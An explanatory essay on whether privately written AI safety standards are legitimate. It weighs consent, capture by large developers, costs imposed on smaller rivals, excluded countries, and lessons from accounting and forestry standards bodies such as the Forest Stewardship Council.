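Legitimacy is a rule's claim to acceptance by the people it affects. Defenders of a rule usually appeal to one of three grounds. The first is participation, meaning that the people affected, or their representatives, helped make the rule. The second is fair procedure, meaning that the rule-makers disclosed their interests, heard objections and gave reasons. The third is results, meaning that the rule protects people well, whoever wrote it.

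A rule can meet one standard of legitimacy well and another badly. The Dumfries House Principles state that "technical power confers no right to govern" (Freedom Bunker), and Demis Hassabis said at their launch that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone" (The National). But the drafting talks were confidential, so outsiders could not see which proposals the drafters had rejected, or why.

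Acceptance also depends on who is asked. Mueller and Yoo distinguish a standards body's internal legitimacy, among its participants and the companies that might adopt its rules, from its external legitimacy, among society at large. They consider external legitimacy at least as important for AI. The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), showed why a private regulator may struggle to have both. Different audiences want different things from it, and it can lose one audience's trust by satisfying another. For example, developers would want an AI standards body to keep test results confidential, while a hospital worried about cyberattacks would want to read them.

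### What merchants agreed to

Consent is a good justification for the cotton trade's rules, because even the harsh ones mostly affect merchants who accepted them in exchange for something. A merchant who dislikes the rules can argue for a change or leave the trade.

The argument weakens when the risk falls on somebody else. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer and its customers $5 million in delay, and skipping it would expose strangers to an expected loss of $20 million. The developer and its customers could unanimously agree to skip the test, and people as a whole would be $15 million worse off. Their voluntary agreement would not show whether the strangers should accept the result.

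Leaving is also harder than in the cotton trade. In *Infrastructural Ordering*, Schramm (2026) argues that some digital systems become infrastructure because others depend on them across many areas of life and cannot easily switch. Whoever runs such a system can limit what others do without issuing any rule. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls. In 2022, Ukrainian forces preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea had no connection there, either because Musk cut it off or because he declined to switch it on. Schramm thinks foundation models are approaching the status of infrastructure. Outsiders such as the hospital in the earlier example have no service to cancel in protest.

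Requiring consent from everyone affected would go too far. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that giving a say to everyone whose interests a decision might affect would mean giving nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. A workable scheme therefore needs representatives, and someone has to decide whom they represent.

### The case for private rules

Mueller and Yoo begin by asking what private rules should be compared with. An ideal regulator would be democratically accountable, expert, quick, specific and cheap to run. No real institution is all of these, since the procedures that make a regulator accountable also slow it down. Rejecting private standards because they fall short of the ideal would commit what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy. Mueller and Yoo compare them instead with the governments that exist, and find four advantages:

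- **Expertise.** Developers see new risks and failures first. Governments compete for the same specialists in a market where a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 a year.
- **Speed.** European officials spent more than a year on an AI law that assumed each system would have a single use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.
- **Reach.** A law ordinarily stops at the border, but a company anywhere can adopt a published standard.
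- **Weak alternatives.** Governments have tried for years to agree on privacy and data flows, with little success, and would probably find AI no easier.

This case is serious, but it supports open bodies that include public-interest groups and academics much better than it supports three companies agreeing on rules among themselves. The speed argument is weaker for open bodies, because wide participation takes time, as Europe's late standards for high-risk AI systems show.

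The evidence on results is also mixed. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the analyst Anton Leicht objects that private governance mostly acts after the harm, and that only a government can stop a reckless release. He doubts that the threat of lawsuits would deter developers who believe their next model will transform the world. Mueller and Yoo answer that companies will adopt strict standards to avoid heavier regulation. But the threat of regulation works only if officials understand the technology well enough to regulate it, and Leicht fears that outsourcing governance would leave them knowing less. He would accept private governance only if the state also invested in its own expertise.

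### Capture by the largest companies

Capture happens when the people a body is supposed to restrain come to control it. Large companies can employ staff solely to follow and draft standards, while a charity might send one person to a few meetings. The companies also know more about the technology, so other participants may not notice when a technical choice favours the company that proposed it.

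Mueller and Yoo reply that governments have the same problem, citing a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with officials as public-interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers have different interests and can keep one another in check. This second argument is weaker for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all develop large closed models, although Google also makes chips and sells cloud services.

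The best-known study of who wins in private standard-setting is *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their dealings with three bodies. Two of them, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, produce about 85 percent of international product standards. The third, the International Accounting Standards Board, writes rules for company accounts.

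European companies had more influence over product standards, while American companies did better in accounting. Economic power does not explain this difference, since it should have helped American companies in both. Büthe and Mattli attributed it to how each country organises standard-setting at home. European companies worked through a single body in each country, which told them early about new proposals and represented them abroad. The United States had hundreds of competing product-standards organisations, so its companies often heard about proposals late and lacked a united position. In accounting, the positions were reversed because the United States had one strong private standard-setter.

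The study relied on what companies reported about themselves and did not survey the public. Still, it suggests that letting anyone attend is not enough, because people who hear about a draft late, or who have no organisation to speak for them, will have little influence. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write the first draft, everyone else has the disadvantage of joining late.

Who hires the auditor also matters. Under the White House Accord, each developer picks its own auditor, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this as a way to get specialist scrutiny without the usual problems of government licensing. Leicht compares private AI regulators to the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 crisis. Companies generally chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Without public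 reports, a lenient auditor would be hard to spot.

### Rules that raise rivals' costs

A safety rule can help the companies that wrote it by burdening their competitors. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10 percent. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this objection to the accord, which anticipates that its measures might later become law. The six signatories already had most of the staff and committees the accord calls for, while smaller developers and those that publish open models would have to create them.

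Defenders of costly tests reply that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so a test may be justified even if some companies cannot afford it. That defence works for a test that finds real dangers, but not for paperwork that large companies happen to have already. Since the people who would write the rule also gain from it, someone else should decide whether it finds real dangers or only requires such paperwork. Competition law can punish the worst abuses, but only after a company has been shut out of the market.

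### The countries and people who are missing

Most countries have no part in writing these rules. 李 lists six people the planners of the Standards Authority had considered as leaders or scientific advisers, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR. Several are independent of the three companies, but all six are based in the United States. Two days before 李's report, according to Stan, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI.

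Such a gap can narrow, as it did in accounting. Daugirdas recounts in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that accountants' associations from ten countries, nearly all of them rich, founded the International Accounting Standards Board. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its rules. As adoption spread, critics objected that nobody outside business had a seat, and the organization gained a monitoring board that states control. Daugirdas draws on this and similar cases to argue that states remain the gatekeepers of private rule-making, because they can endorse a private body's rules and later withdraw that endorsement.

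Defenders of private AI norms can say that countries will consent to them by adopting them. But while a country that rejects an accounting rule can keep it out of its own companies' accounts, rejecting an AI norm doesn't shield a country from the norm's effects. If a company in San Francisco sets its release threshold too high, a criminal anywhere could use the model against that country's hospitals.

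Adding charities and campaign groups would solve only part of this. At the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, developing countries complained that some groups, especially from richer countries, had a stronger voice than many small states. Developing countries also led the effort to restrict how the World Health Organization (WHO) deals with private bodies. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest funder and had reserved nearly all its contributions for projects it chose. A standards body that depends on AI companies' money would invite the same distrust.

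Authoritarian governments may also object to campaign groups taking part in rule-making. Daugirdas cites a study which found that international organisations are more open to private participants when their member states are more democratic. Giving campaign groups votes on AI rules could make the rules more acceptable to Canada but harder for China to sign up to. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), to which staff at Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, instead proposes a system centred on the United Nations. That would give every country a seat, but Mueller and Yoo expect agreements among governments to be slow and hampered by geopolitical rivalry.

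### Value judgments inside technical rules

A technical standard can settle a moral question without anyone debating it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a benchmark for bias, which requires an assumption about how much discrimination is acceptable. A danger threshold requires a similar assumption about risk. Engineers may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster, but they cannot use engineering to decide whether the benefits justify that risk.

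One reply is to have experts estimate the risk and a more representative body decide how much is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators would work this way, with governments setting the outcomes. This division of work is never complete, because experts also choose which harms to measure. Counting deaths but not lost livelihoods, for example, involves a judgment about which harms matter. Publishing the reasons for such choices would at least let outsiders challenge them.

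### A standards body in which outsiders vote

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives outsiders far more power than any AI scheme has so far. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded it in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. It sets rules for responsible forestry, and independent auditors check whether forest owners follow them.

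Members of the Forest Stewardship Council belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies cannot win a vote by recruiting more members, the tactic steel producers used in *Allied Tube*.

Many standards bodies don't require consensus within each group of participants, so they can approve a proposal that most members of one group oppose. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group, which doesn't require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil-society groups make up 15 percent of participants and most of them oppose a proposal. The body could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else supports the proposal and has seriously tried to resolve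 the objections.

| | Forest Stewardship Council | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental, social and business groups | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Votes for outsiders | Two of three chambers | None announced |
| Votes for poorer countries | Half of each chamber | None announced |
| Main source of money | Fees from certified businesses | Probably AI companies |
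| Main reason to comply | Buyers who want certified wood | Not yet clear |

Hassabis's proposal for a board made up mostly of outside experts would narrow the legitimacy gap, but independent experts would not be representatives of the people the rules affect. People in Lagos, for example, could not replace a board member who voted against their interests.

The FSC also needed customers who cared. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore explained in 2002 that such schemes get their authority from the market instead of the state. After a campaign by environmental groups, the American retailer Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood. Cashore distinguished companies that accept a scheme because it is profitable from those that think it is right or take it for granted. Acceptance that depends on profit is easier to win but also to lose. An AI scheme would need large buyers,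 such as governments and banks, to insist on certified models even when the main danger is to people other than the buyers.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives outsiders votes, but this has not settled every dispute. Greenpeace International left in 2018 because it thought the scheme protected forests too inconsistently. Forest owners and timber companies who disliked the FSC's terms set up rival schemes, and the largest network of these now certifies more forest than the FSC. AI developers could likewise create or choose a more lenient standards body. Mueller and Yoo think public criticism would discourage this, but the forestry record suggests that many companies can tolerate the criticism.

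### What broader consent would cost in time

An AI standards body could answer each objection with a change to its design, though most of the changes would slow it down.

| Objection | Design feature | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Separate chambers, money for public-interest members, and auditors whom the body assigns | Any chamber can block a rule, so members must negotiate longer |
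| Higher costs for rivals | Duties that depend on a model's danger, published reasons, and an appeal for smaller developers | An appeal may delay the rule |
| Missing countries and public | Reserved votes for countries without a frontier developer, early notice and translated drafts | Longer consultation |
| Hidden value judgments | Experts estimate the risk, and the chambers or governments decide what is acceptable | Two decisions instead of one |

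If translation takes 30 days, consultation 60 and an appeal 45, these steps add about four and a half months, not counting the time needed to negotiate a compromise. If Chinese models are still about seven months behind American ones, a rule proposed when a dangerous capability first appeared might take effect only shortly before other developers reached it. The FSC is even slower, as the last major revision of its principles took from 2009 to 2012, and the detailed indicators for applying them followed in 2015.

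Some delay is useful. Mueller and Yoo recall that in the 1980s ISO planned a set of internet standards in advance, with the backing of many governments. ISO's standards lost to simpler ones that engineers had already shown to work. Past a certain size, though, adding participants brings more deadlock and little extra legitimacy.

A standards body could save time by reserving the slow procedure for decisions about values. The chambers might decide once a year how much risk is acceptable, and technical staff could then take only days to update the tests within that limit. For emergencies, the staff could issue a temporary rule that lapses after 90 days unless every chamber approves it. People outside the industry would still live under some rules they had not approved, but only for three months at a time.
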